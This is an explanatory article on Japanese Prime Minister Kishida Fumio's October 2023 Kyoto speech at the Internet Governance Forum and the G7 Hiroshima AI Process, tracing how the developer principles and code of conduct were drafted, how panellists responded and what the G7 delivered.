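# Kishida Fumio's October 2023 Kyoto speech on generative AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

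## What was the Hiroshima AI Process when Kishida spoke?

On 9 October 2023 Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, gave the keynote speech at a special session on AI in Kyoto, during the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF). He spoke about the Hiroshima AI Process, an attempt by the G7 governments to agree on common rules for generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that create new text, images, audio or video. The speech has a place in the history of AI governance because Kishida presented a project of a few rich democracies to an audience that included people from many other countries, three weeks before the G7 leaders adopted a code of conduct for AI developers.

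The process was just over four months old when Kishida spoke. It had a working group, a survey of member governments, ten draft principles and a year-end deadline, but no finished rules.

### The forum and the G7

The IGF goes back to a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, where governments could not agree who should control the internet's core infrastructure. They instead created a forum to discuss the question, with no power to supervise anyone or adopt binding decisions. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part "on an equal footing", as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts it in *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023). States are unlikely to let a meeting of that kind make law for them.

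The Kyoto meeting, held from 8 to 12 October 2023, was the forum's eighteenth and its first in Japan. The ministry counted 6,279 people on site, a record for the forum, and at least 3,000 more online. The first of the meeting's eight sub-themes covered AI and other emerging technologies, and the others included cybersecurity and digital divides. Kishida spoke at the opening ceremony and then at the AI session.

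The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for each calendar year, and its government hosts the leaders' summit, chairs the ministers' meetings and prepares the first drafts for negotiation. This gives the presidency a good deal of control over what the group discusses. Italy was due to take over from Japan in January 2024, so Japan had until the end of 2023 to finish anything it wanted to complete as chair.

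G7 meetings produce political commitments, which parliaments don't ratify and courts can't enforce. A government that ignores one risks only embarrassment and the irritation of its partners.

### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI was one of six subjects they discussed, and their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) covered generative AI in one paragraph. The ministers saw a need to "take stock in the near term" of the technology's opportunities and challenges. They planned further talks, which could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

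The ministers gave more space to what they called interoperability between AI governance frameworks. Countries could keep different rules at home as long as the tools for applying them, such as technical standards and assessment methods, were compatible enough for a company or regulator in one country to understand what another requires. The ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and adopted an action plan for interoperability. So the G7 had already given up on a single rulebook before the Hiroshima AI Process existed. The ministers were also already planning for the Kyoto forum. They promised to work for its success and planned to present a collection of practices against disinformation there.

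Three weeks later the leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications excerpted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), they told ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 working group that would discuss generative AI "in an inclusive manner" by the end of the year. Two international bodies were to help. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), whose members are mostly rich democracies, researches policy and sets standards. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), launched in 2020, runs practical projects with governments and outside experts. The leaders' suggested topics repeated those from Takasaki nearly word for word.

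In their modest mandate, the leaders asked for discussions and did not mention principles or a code of conduct. But there was pressure to go further. RTÉ reported in *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate panel that same week that government intervention would be critical, and that members of the European Parliament had just taken a first step towards regulating ChatGPT across the EU.

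The working group was created on 30 May and held its first two meetings on 31 May and 5 July, according to 上河辺's *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, written for the Japanese digital-policy foundation JIPDEC. In June Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers.

### The August work plan

On 4 August 2023 the Japanese government took a timetable to its AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts who advise on AI policy. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023), a one-page plan for the rest of the year, set out four steps:

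| Planned date | Meeting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Around September | G7 ministers, online | Agree an interim report for the leaders |
| 9 October | High-level multi-stakeholder meeting at the IGF in Kyoto | Explain the process and hear from non-G7 countries, international organisations, industry, academics and civil society |
| Autumn | G7 leaders, by video | Receive the interim report |
| November to December | G7 ministers, online | Complete the results and report them to the leaders |

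The session where Kishida gave his keynote was therefore a planned stage of the G7's work. Ministers would have agreed an interim text before outsiders gave their views. The outsiders could still hope to affect the final version, but the G7 had chosen the starting point without them.

Matsumoto Takeaki, the minister for internal affairs and communications, told the council that the other G7 members had agreed to report to the leaders within the year. The council also discussed a draft of the interim results, which the government kept confidential. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), omit the members' comments on the draft. The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* (2023), expected the interim report to include a draft code of conduct covering companies' basic responsibilities, disclosure and the management of content. In September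 the ministers produced only an outline of principles for a possible code.

### The ministers' statement of 7 September

The ministers met by video for an hour on the evening of 7 September, Japan time, with the OECD and GPAI present. The G7 (2023) ministers endorsed four items for presentation to the leaders:

1. a report by the OECD taking stock of the priority risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI;
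2. work towards international guiding principles applicable to all AI actors;
3. the development of a code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems;
4. project-based cooperation in support of responsible AI tools and best practices.

Only the OECD report was complete. The ministers had in mind joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, such as research into detecting AI-generated disinformation. The principles and the code had been promised but not completed, and Kishida's speech a month later was largely about them.

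Two terms determined who those promises covered. "AI actors" are all the people and organisations with a part in an AI system's life, and the ministers named developers, deployers and users. "Advanced AI systems" is less precise. The ministers gave examples, "in particular foundation models and generative AI", but no definition or threshold of size or ability. A developer trains a foundation model on a very large body of data, and others can then adapt it to many different tasks. The wording suited a fast-moving technology, but a company with a model of middling size or ability could not have told from it whether the code would apply.

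The ministers aimed to have principles for all AI actors by the end of the year, as part of a wider policy framework. They treated the developers' code as more pressing, calling it "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". It was to rest on a separate set of principles for developers, which the ministers did not list among the four items but promised a few paragraphs later. They said the code and these principles would both go to the leaders for discussion, but set no date for either.

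They outlined ten points that the developers' principles could contain. Developers would take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system, and look for and reduce vulnerabilities afterwards. They would publish what their models can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate, share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academics, and disclose how they manage risk. They would guard against insider threats as well as cyberattacks, and use watermarks or similar techniques to let people recognise AI-generated content. Developers would also research and invest in ways to reduce risks, prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change, global health and education, and help develop international technical standards and follow them.

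Japan chaired the process, but several of the draft's points, including those on insider threats, watermarking and reporting capabilities and limitations, closely resemble voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Takaichi Sanae, Japan's science and technology minister, had cited the American commitments at the August council meeting as a sign of how fast other countries were moving.

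### What G7 governments feared and hoped for

On the day of the ministers' meeting, the OECD published *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a stocktaking report that gives the results of Japan's June questionnaire. According to 上河辺, every respondent named disinformation, and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, as a risk of generative AI, and most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, listed the same top three risks in the same order, followed by exaggerated bias and discrimination, in testimony to a parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca.

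According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), G7 members also agreed unanimously on the benefits, placing higher productivity, more innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges among the greatest opportunities. Members stressed health care and the climate as well.

These figures come from a small survey. The group has seven countries and the EU, so "every respondent" means at most eight answers, all from governments. The OECD called the results a "snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023. They are good evidence of what worried officials that summer, but weak evidence of which risks were largest.

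The ten draft points only partly matched the concerns raised in the survey. Watermarking and the planned research on detection directly addressed disinformation, which every respondent had named as a concern. Copyright, which ranked second, appeared in none of the ten points; the ministers said only that they would "continue to consider" it along with data protection. Privacy came up once, as something a company's published policies should cover. Most of the draft dealt with the safety and security of the models. One likely reason is that leading developers had already made promises on these matters, whereas copyright and privacy fell under national laws that differed among G7 members.

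### Why Japan wanted to lead

Japanese officials could reasonably see the Hiroshima AI Process as a third round of work they had started. Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2016, and at a meeting of information and communications ministers in Takamatsu that April, its minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development. The ministers at Takasaki traced the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, back to that discussion. Japan also presided over the G20, the larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, in 2019. According to 上河辺, the Japanese government submitted its own "human-centric" AI principles to the G20, whose ministers agreed a non-binding set drawn from the OECD's.

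In August 2023, Matsumoto told the AI Strategy Council that Japan wanted to lead the discussion on international rules. Shiraishi (白石, 2023), in *【1 分解説】広島 AI プロセスとは？*, a briefing for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, saw a geopolitical aim behind the project, with the G7 hoping to take the initiative on rules while China and others were rapidly developing and using generative AI.

There was also anxiety about Japan's own industry. Murai Hideki, the prime minister's adviser in charge of the government's AI team, spoke at the council of a sense of crisis over the country's competitiveness, and one council member said Japan would inevitably lose to the United States in building large-scale AI. Both were talking about domestic policy, so the Cabinet Office minutes do not prove that weakness at home drove the diplomacy. But a country that expects to rely on foreign models has a clear interest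 in what their developers promise.

The EU was negotiating its AI Act, a binding regulation, throughout the G7's drafting. Japan preferred guidelines and voluntary commitments. In slides for a cloud-industry conference, the internal affairs ministry (総務省) labelled this approach "soft law" and the AI Act "hard law", with interoperability as the link between them. But in April the governing Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) had argued in its *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023) that it was time to reconsider how much distance Japan should keep from European and American regulation.

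Shiraishi noted that Europe stressed regulation while Japan stressed progress and use, and that this difference might slow agreement. In September the ministers dealt with it by letting each jurisdiction follow the principles through legislation, voluntary commitments or a combination. The EU could therefore sign up without weakening its planned law, and Japan could do so without promising to pass one.

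## What did Kishida say in Kyoto on 9 October 2023?

Kishida gave two addresses that morning, and only the second was about AI. The Internet Governance Forum posted the live captions of both on a single page, *IGF 2023* (2023), so they are easy to mistake for one speech. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan published a separate English translation of each in *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), both labelled "provisional".

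### The opening remarks

In his welcome at the opening ceremony, which began at about 10:30, Kishida said that the forum's "open, democratic, and inclusive processes" matched Japan's values, and he called the internet a foundation of democratic society. He wanted it to stay free and "unfragmented", meaning not split into separate national or regional networks.

He also listed harms that the internet has made possible, including illegal content, disinformation, cyberattacks and cybercrime, and offered the forum's multi-stakeholder approach as the answer. He also promoted Data Free Flow with Trust, a Japanese proposal for letting data cross borders freely under conditions that people can trust.

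He did not mention AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had discussed it a few minutes earlier in a video message, saying he was appointing an advisory body on AI that would make preliminary recommendations by the end of the year. The G7 ministers had set themselves the same deadline for their principles for all AI actors. Kishida did not mention the UN body in the keynote either, and neither man explained how the two efforts would fit together.

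### The keynote

The AI session began at 11:00, and Kishida spoke first. His keynote is roughly 700 words long in English, and only about a third of it concerns the Hiroshima AI Process.

Kishida began by comparing generative AI with the internet, saying it was "about to change human history". The Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Panel V* (2023), the organisers' description of the session, had gone further by also invoking the industrial revolution. Kishida credited the internet with connecting people across time and space and with remarkable progress in democracy, the economy and society. He had listed the internet's harms at the opening ceremony but left them out of this comparison.

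Kishida then turned to the technology's benefits. He said that his discussions with young researchers and AI developers that year had shown him its "infinite possibilities". Asia News Network, in *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*, reported that he attended a lecture on generative AI at the University of Tokyo during his August holiday. He named new drugs, new medical treatments and more efficient work as benefits, but gave no example of a particular system or result.

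He then said the government would finish an economic package by the end of October, with "strong support for both AI development and utilization". For development he mentioned computing services and foundation models, and for utilization he mentioned adoption by small and medium-sized firms and uses in medicine. He did not give a sum. According to 上河辺, the economy ministry was already preparing a scheme to support companies that build foundation models, so at least part of this was under way before he spoke. The package was an odd topic for an international forum, but it fits the worry about Japan's competitiveness that his advisers had voiced in August.

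The only risks he named were sophisticated fake images and disinformation that disrupt society. One remedy he suggested was technologies that can "prove and confirm the originator of the information". He may have been thinking of Originator Profile, a digital technology against disinformation. A week earlier, on 2 October, he told The Yomiuri Shimbun in an interview that he wanted the G7 to discuss it in the Hiroshima AI Process (*PM Kishida keen to discuss use of Originator Profile technology*, 2023).

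Originator technology shows readers who published a picture, whether or not AI was involved. It differs from watermarking, which the G7 ministers had included in their September outline and which shows that an AI system made the picture. Originator technology could help a newspaper prove that an article is its own, but it can't prove that the article is true.

Kishida wanted humanity to pool its wisdom and find a balance "between promotion and regulation", but he did not say where that balance lay. Every G7 member, including the EU and Japan, could accept this wording.

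He then described the Hiroshima AI Process. He said he had proposed it at the May summit and that the leaders had told their ministers to "deliver the results within this year". His wording made the mandate sound firmer than it was, since the leaders' communiqué had asked only for discussions by the end of the year. The next two sentences, about the coming documents, are the most important in the speech.

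Kishida said that because people everywhere use generative AI across borders, the Hiroshima AI Process would use the forum to gather views from government, academia, civil society and the private sector. 上河辺 notes that Japan had already expressed hope, at a G20 meeting of digital ministers in August, that the Kyoto discussion of generative AI would connect with the G20's own.

Kishida continued that "we will lead the creation of international rules" by listening to people from beyond the G7. He said the rules would let the whole international community, including the Global South (roughly, developing countries), enjoy the benefits of safe AI and achieve economic growth and better living conditions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications treated this commitment as the keynote's main message when it summarised the forum nine days later.

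Kishida described a wide group of beneficiaries but a much smaller group of decision-makers. "We" could mean Japan or the G7, but either way "we" lead and everyone else offers opinions. He mentioned the Global South only as a beneficiary. "Rules" is a strong word for a set of principles and a code that governments could apply through voluntary commitments.

He closed by hoping that people would remember the session as "a turning point in the discussion on Generative AI".

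### What was new in the timetable

Kishida said the Hiroshima AI Process would develop common principles for all AI actors "by the end of this year". He called these principles indispensable for AI that people can rely on. He also said that "as an urgent issue" the G7 was working on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems, in preparation for an online G7 summit that autumn.

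He thus mentioned the later document first. The developer texts were due to go to the G7 leaders in the autumn, and the wider principles would follow by the end of December. A listener could easily have thought that the G7 would agree on principles for everyone first and then write something stricter for developers.

Nearly all of this was in the statement that the G7 ministers had adopted on 7 September:

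| Document | Ministers on 7 September | Kishida on 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for all AI actors | By the end of the year | By the end of the year |
| Principles and code of conduct for developers | To go to the leaders for discussion, with no date | In preparation for an online leaders' summit in the autumn |

The ministers had also promised to write principles for the deployment and use of advanced systems. The day after the speech, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a summary that included Kishida's two main points, that the developers' code was urgent and that principles for all AI actors would be ready by the end of the year.

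The ministers had agreed a month earlier to extend the principles to all AI actors, so Kishida was reporting on their work in Kyoto rather than making a new proposal. He added a date for the developer texts. This was only partly new, because the government's August work plan had included a video meeting of G7 leaders in the autumn. But the plan had the leaders receiving only an interim report, while Kishida publicly linked the developer texts to the meeting.

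Kishida said the G7 was "working on" the developer texts "in preparation for" the summit, but he did not say that the leaders would adopt them. The work was probably well advanced, because ten days later Asia News Network, in *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), cited unnamed sources who said the G7 had agreed on the developers' guidelines in principle.

### "Reliable" or "trustworthy" AI?

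The two English versions of the keynote differ in ways that matter when quoting it. The Prime Minister's Office translated the speech from Japanese. The forum's captioners produced an English text live, and they warn that it is not an authoritative record.

One of the captioners' mistakes changes the meaning of the main commitment. In the captions, the G7 is preparing a code of conduct for "organized nations developing advanced AI systems", as though the code would apply to governments. The intended word was surely "organizations", the term used in the September statement. The official translation has "developers". The captioners also wrote "international roles" where Kishida promised international rules. The official translation has a smaller mistake, "generated AI" instead of "generative AI".

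The official translation has "reliable AI" throughout, while the captions have "trustworthy AI". In English these are different ideas. A reliable system works consistently, whereas "trustworthy" is a term the G7 ministers took from the OECD's recommendation on AI and used alongside human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Someone who read only the official translation might conclude that Kishida cared about whether AI works and had dropped those principles.

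The Kyoto wording looks like a translator's choice and almost certainly doesn't reflect a change of policy. The usual Japanese phrase is 信頼できるAI (*shinrai dekiru AI*), and either English word can translate it. The Japanese text of the G7 (2023) ministers' September statement uses this phrase where the English has "trustworthy AI". Kishida used it again at an OECD event in May 2024. It appears in the title of the Japanese text of that speech, *安全、安心で信頼できるＡＩに向けて* (2024), and the English version, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, has "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

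Another discrepancy is harder to resolve. In the official translation, the purpose of balancing promotion and regulation is to reduce the risks of generative AI. The captions continue with "while maximizing its benefits to all of us". Either the interpreter added the phrase or the official translators dropped it. The phrase makes the sentence a little friendlier to industry, but it was already clear from the economic package that Kishida wanted Japan to develop and use more AI.

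### What the press reported

The news agencies mostly emphasized the autumn summit. *G-7 to draw up AI code of conduct this autumn* (2023), a Jiji Press report carried by Arab News, opened with Kishida announcing a plan for a video conference of G7 leaders, who would draw up guidelines and a code for AI developers. Several paragraphs later, it described the year-end principles as guidelines that would also cover users of generative AI.

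The Japan Times opened with almost the same sentences as Jiji, but changed the description of the Hiroshima AI Process from an initiative for "international rulemaking" to one for "international best practices". The newspaper's phrase is closer to what a voluntary code could achieve, though Kishida had spoken of rules.

A report on the news platform Nordot opened instead with the economic package and its support for AI development. It covered the G7's guidelines for developers last and did not mention the principles for all AI actors.

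Kishida set the end of 2023 as the deadline for the principles for all AI actors and linked the developers' code to the autumn summit. Some trade press reports confused the dates. BTW Media, in the headline of *Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), reported that an AI code of conduct would be ready by the end of 2023. HRM Asia, in *Japan leads G7 in drafting code of conduct for generative AI* (2023), still described the speech as upcoming two days after he gave it.

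None of these reports presented the extension to all AI actors as Kishida's new idea. The agencies that led with the G7 treated the summit and the code of conduct for developers as the main news, which was a fair reading of the speech.

### What Kishida left out

Kishida talked about regulation and rules but did not say who would check whether developers followed the code, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The ministers had not settled these questions in September, so he had no agreed answers to announce.

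Kishida named no AI company or model, although senior executives from Google and Meta were on the panel, as the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records. He also did not mention copyright or privacy, both of which most G7 governments had named as risks in the survey Japan sent out in June. The organisers had asked how to develop generative AI without widening language and gender divides, and he answered only with his general promise to the Global South.

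Kishida also did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to build weapons. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, did touch on the subject in his keynote soon afterwards, remarking that "some even talk about existential threats". But the G7 ministers had not mentioned such threats in September, and Kishida kept close to what they had agreed, so his silence is poor evidence that he thought the danger small.

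## How did the other speakers respond, and did they shape the G7 texts?

The other speakers mostly praised the Hiroshima AI Process, but few of their requests appeared in the developer principles that the G7 leaders welcomed three weeks later. The timing made this likely, since G7 representatives reached basic agreement on the draft at an informal meeting in Kyoto the same day as the panel, according to Asia News Network and November slides from the Cabinet Office (内閣府). The wording changed after that, but the panel came too late to affect the basic design.

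### Who was on stage

Kishida did not hear the discussion. After his keynote, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Knudsen of the OECD gave theirs. The announcer then told the audience that the prime minister could not stay, according to the captions in the IGF's *Opening Session* (2023).

Ema Arisa, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, moderated. The minutes of a November meeting, AI戦略会議 (2023), list her as a member of the government's AI Strategy Council. In September, her university's Institute for Future Initiatives had urged the G7 to support a forum for continuing multi-stakeholder discussion of AI.

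Eight people answered Ema's questions. Three worked for Google or Meta. Kent Walker ran global affairs at Google, Nick Clegg held the same role at Meta, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, was a Google vice president who also chaired the forum's Leadership Panel. The others were Murai Jun, a Keio University professor and internet pioneer; officials from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore; and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. None of the eight represented a civil-society group. Ema gave speakers three or five minutes per answer, and the captions record no questions from the audience.

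### The draft under discussion

Suzuki Junji, by then Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, asked the panel for "frank opinions" on the developer principles and the code of conduct. His outline mostly followed the ministers' September points, but he added that developers should make sure appropriate data went into their systems.

Ema added some details in her questions, including transparency reports and "data input control measures". She also asked if there should be tools to monitor whether developers followed the texts.

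The point about data indicates how far the drafting had got. The September outline had not covered training data, and a Japanese official still referred to its ten points on 8 October. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which the European Commission published on 13 October, has an eleventh point, on "data input controls and audits". Suzuki and Ema were evidently working from something very close to that draft.

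A draft code also existed, since Ema and Clegg both referred to it, but the governments asked for public comment on the principles rather than the code. As late as 24 October, SIIA (2023), an American software trade association, called the code "forthcoming" in its comments to the US government.

### Google, Meta and Maria Ressa

Walker welcomed Japan's leadership and asked for rules that took account of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. His main example of a benefit was Google's work on the structures of 200 million proteins, which he said more than a million researchers were using. He also said that democracies faced hard trade-offs, above all between security and openness. Publishing a model lets outsiders study and improve it, but it also gives access to people who want to misuse it. Google proposed keeping model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, "secure when necessary"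 and open when possible.

Clegg favoured openness much more strongly. He argued that otherwise only a few institutions with enough money, chips and data would control the technology. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for others to download, and he pointed to the Japanese company ELYZA, which had adapted it to Japanese. Open release fits badly with the draft's sixth principle, which suggests that developers secure their model weights, because a company can't secure weights it has already published. The G7 kept that suggestion in the final principles and did not mention open models in either version.

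Clegg also wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on standards for identifying AI-made images, before the many elections due in 2024. He was less hopeful about identifying AI-written text. He described two technical problems, that people will mix their own work with AI output and that a label has to stay with a picture when it moves from one platform to another. Asked which future result mattered most, he chose transparency, including about how companies use data and test their models for safety.

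Both men recommended things their companies were already doing. Google had its own marking tool, SynthID, and Meta had made open release part of its strategy. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but neither company offered to do much that it would have found difficult.

Ressa had been far more critical in her keynote. She described social media as humanity's first contact with AI. She argued that its business model causes the disinformation problem, because companies make money by holding people's attention, and lies laced with fear and anger hold it better than facts do. She wanted to end "surveillance for profit" and bias in code, and to support journalism.

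If she is right, watermarks can only help a little, because a platform can promote a lie written by a person just as easily as one written by a machine. She was criticizing the systems that choose what people see, while the G7 was writing rules for developers of the most capable models. Clegg came closest to replying when he said that AI had cut the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook by about 60% in 18 to 24 months. This is a useful result, but it doesn't answer her point about lies. A member of Japan's AI Strategy Council later complained that the finished principles barely addressed disinformation, according to AI戦略会議.

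### Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia and the ITU

Luciano Mazza, of Brazil's foreign ministry, noted that only a few companies in very few countries, mostly G7 members, had developed large language models. He accepted that this made the Hiroshima AI Process particularly relevant, since the G7 governments were closest to the developers. But he wanted the list of risks to include a wider gap between rich and poor countries, and he wanted companies to adapt their models and training data to local conditions.

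He also asked that the discussions move "in due course" to multilateral bodies, mentioning the UN's planned Global Digital Compact. He feared that separate institutions would produce separate rules, and he thought countries would feel more ownership of a process they all took part in. But in 2026, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a coalition of groups was still asking for broader participation, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*.

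Denise Wong, of Singapore's media and technology regulator, made the most practical proposal. She wanted policymakers and industry to write a "shared responsibility framework" setting out what each party must do as a model passes from its developer to the companies that build on it and then to users. Developers would explain how they built and tested the model and what kinds of data they used. Users would learn the model's limitations and whether the developer would use what they typed to improve it. She suggested consulting the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Forum of Small States as well.

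Indonesia's vice minister, Nezar Patria, offered his country as a bridge between governments at different stages of AI development. When Ema asked how to involve more people in the principles and the code, Patria said this was "still a big question" for Indonesia too.

Bogdan-Martin said that 2.6 billion people were still offline. She wanted the principles and the code to cover internet access and to include specific commitments from companies on skills and perhaps on the gender gap. She also asked the G7 to treat technical standards as a prerequisite for carrying out the principles, and to use the UN as a "catalyst".

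### Who would check?

Ema asked Murai and Cerf about monitoring. Murai wanted developers to take responsibility for assessing themselves first, and to include the individuals involved in the work. He said a third party or independent body should also monitor them and share what it learned, and governments should fund research and education to improve the quality of monitoring.

Cerf asked what anyone would measure. Some AI systems have an obvious target, and he had earlier described one at Google that cut the power needed to cool a data centre by 40%. Scoring a language model's answer to an arbitrary question is much harder, and he admitted he had no good method. He suggested starting with high-risk uses, such as medical advice, and making safety the most important measure.

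The two answers are compatible, but Cerf's difficulty has to be resolved first, because an independent auditor isn't much use without an agreed test. One AI Strategy Council member raised similar doubts in November, saying that audits might not catch bias and would go out of date as systems kept learning. Neither Murai nor Cerf said who would choose the auditor or what would happen to a developer that failed.

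The G7 members disagreed most openly about monitoring companies' compliance. According to the website AI Regulation, the EU wanted a mechanism for publicly naming companies that did not comply, while the United States firmly opposed oversight of companies' progress. In the draft, the G7 promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, and it left that paragraph unchanged on 30 October.

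### Originator Profile

Murai also described Originator Profile, the Japanese industry project that Kishida had probably alluded to in his keynote. It attaches an identity to information on the web so that people can trace it to an authorised source. Murai's reason for wanting this differed a little from Kishida's. He said that early language research used books that people could trust, whereas generative AI learns from social media posts, sensor readings and web pages of every kind. Traceable sources would therefore help people who train AI systems as well as people who read the news.

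Asia News Network wrote that the G7 draft "apparently" referred to Originator Profile. This is doubtful, because the data called for in the draft would identify the AI service or model that created a piece of content, not its publisher. The same is true of the final principles, so neither text clearly includes Originator Profile, the technology Kishida favoured.

### What changed by 30 October

The final text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, keeps all eleven principles but alters several of them:

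| Subject | Draft | Text of 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Advanced AI systems | "The most advanced" AI systems |
| Human rights | No systems that "violate human rights" or pose substantial risks to them | Only the wording on substantial risks remains |
| Marking AI content | Watermarks or similar techniques, without user information | The same "where technically feasible"; data "need not include user information" |
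| Information sharing | Risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Evaluation reports added |
| Training data | Controls and audits, with safeguards for personal data and copyright | Measures against harmful bias, and protections for personal data and intellectual property; no audits |

More of these changes loosen the text than tighten it. A few could reflect what speakers said in Kyoto. Clegg had warned that marking content was technically difficult, and Ressa and others had complained about bias. But negotiators could easily have thought of both points themselves. The more distinctive requests, such as Wong's for a division of responsibility and Bogdan-Martin's for commitments on internet access, are missing from the final principles.

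The public consultations had a better chance of changing the wording, though there was little time for it. The EU's survey ran from 13 to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* (2023). The European Commission said afterwards, in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, that the results had informed the final principles.

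Two civil-society respondents got little of what they wanted. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, asked the G7 to turn the introduction's prohibition on systems that violate human rights into a full principle, but the G7 deleted those words. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, wanted developers to involve affected communities and to commit to sharing information about incidents. The final text does not mention affected communities, and its wording on sharing is still only that developers should "work towards" it.

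On 24 October, the US union body DPE (2023) strongly supported the draft's explicit wording on copyright. The final version moved intellectual property into the principle's title but dropped the word "copyright" and the specific safeguards for protected material. Three responses are too few to judge the consultations by. Companies may have had more success, since the narrower scope and the phrase "where technically feasible" are the kind of changes developers would welcome.

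Japan opened its consultation on 24 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023) confirms that it closed on 5 November, six days after the leaders had welcomed the final text. The G7 draft that Japan put out for comment had the same wording as the one the EU had published earlier, so people who replied in the last few days were commenting on a text that the G7 had already replaced. According to the Cabinet Office's November slides, officials planned to use the responses for the all-actor principles, due in December, which partly explains the late closing date.

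### The "exclusive club"

Before Kishida spoke, a civil-society panellist from India had already complained that the G7 excluded most of the world. At a session on 8 October, recorded in the IGF's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023), she welcomed the wider dialogue because the process otherwise "remains an exclusive club of seven countries". She wanted industry, governments, academics and civil society in the same discussion.

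Iida Yoichi, the Japanese official who moderated, replied that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive and was "always looking outward". But he had also said that the working group had held dozens of meetings since June, and that this session, held one day before the G7 agreed on the draft, was "one of the very first steps" in sharing its ideas with others.

There was a case for starting with a few countries. A World Bank specialist on the same panel observed that agreement was hard to reach even within the G7 and would be harder with more countries. The G7 also included the home governments of most leading AI developers, which is a good reason for those governments to draft first but a weaker reason for waiting until October to consult anyone else.

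Diplo's final report on the forum noted that Latin America and Africa supply raw materials, data and labour for AI but have a much smaller role in global discussions about it. In its closing messages, the IGF credited the Hiroshima AI Process with progress and called for transparent and inclusive AI policymaking.

At the end of the panel, Suzuki promised that Japan would aim to reflect the speakers' opinions in the process "going forward". *AI rules to reflect various opinions* (Arab News, 2023) reported that he also met Google and Meta executives at the venue. In November he told the AI Strategy Council that governments, companies and others in Kyoto had expressed support and expectations. The Internet Governance Forum's official summary of the session also led with endorsement. It included calls for wider involvement and worries about a digital divide, but left out the exchange on monitoring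 and Mazza's request to move the work to multilateral bodies.

On 30 October, the G7 (2023) leaders similarly promised to review and update both documents as necessary, including through continuing consultations, and told their ministers to consult people in developing and emerging economies. Countries outside the G7 could therefore hope to influence later versions, though they had played almost no part in writing the first.

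## Did the G7 do what Kishida said it would?

The G7 produced all the documents Kishida had announced in Kyoto. The online summit came later than he had said, and Japan's economic package was two days late. His promise to listen to people outside the G7 had no deadline and is harder to judge.

| What Kishida announced | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and code of conduct for developers | Autumn 2023, in preparation for an online summit | G7 leaders welcomed both on 30 October 2023 |
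| Online G7 summit | Autumn 2023 | The leaders met by video on 6 December 2023 |
| Principles for all AI actors | End of 2023 | G7 ministers endorsed them on 1 December 2023 |
| Japanese economic package with support for AI | End of October 2023 | The cabinet adopted it on 2 November 2023 |
| International rules made by listening to people beyond the G7 | None | Kishida launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 |

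Kishida had tied the developer texts to the G7 summit, but the leaders did not wait for it and issued a written statement on 30 October. They may have hurried because Britain was opening its AI Safety Summit two days later. At the G7 summit in December, they approved the ministers' wider framework, according to a timeline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The economic package came to more than 17 trillion yen. Income-tax cuts and help with rising prices got most of the attention, and AI was a small item.

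### The developer principles and the code

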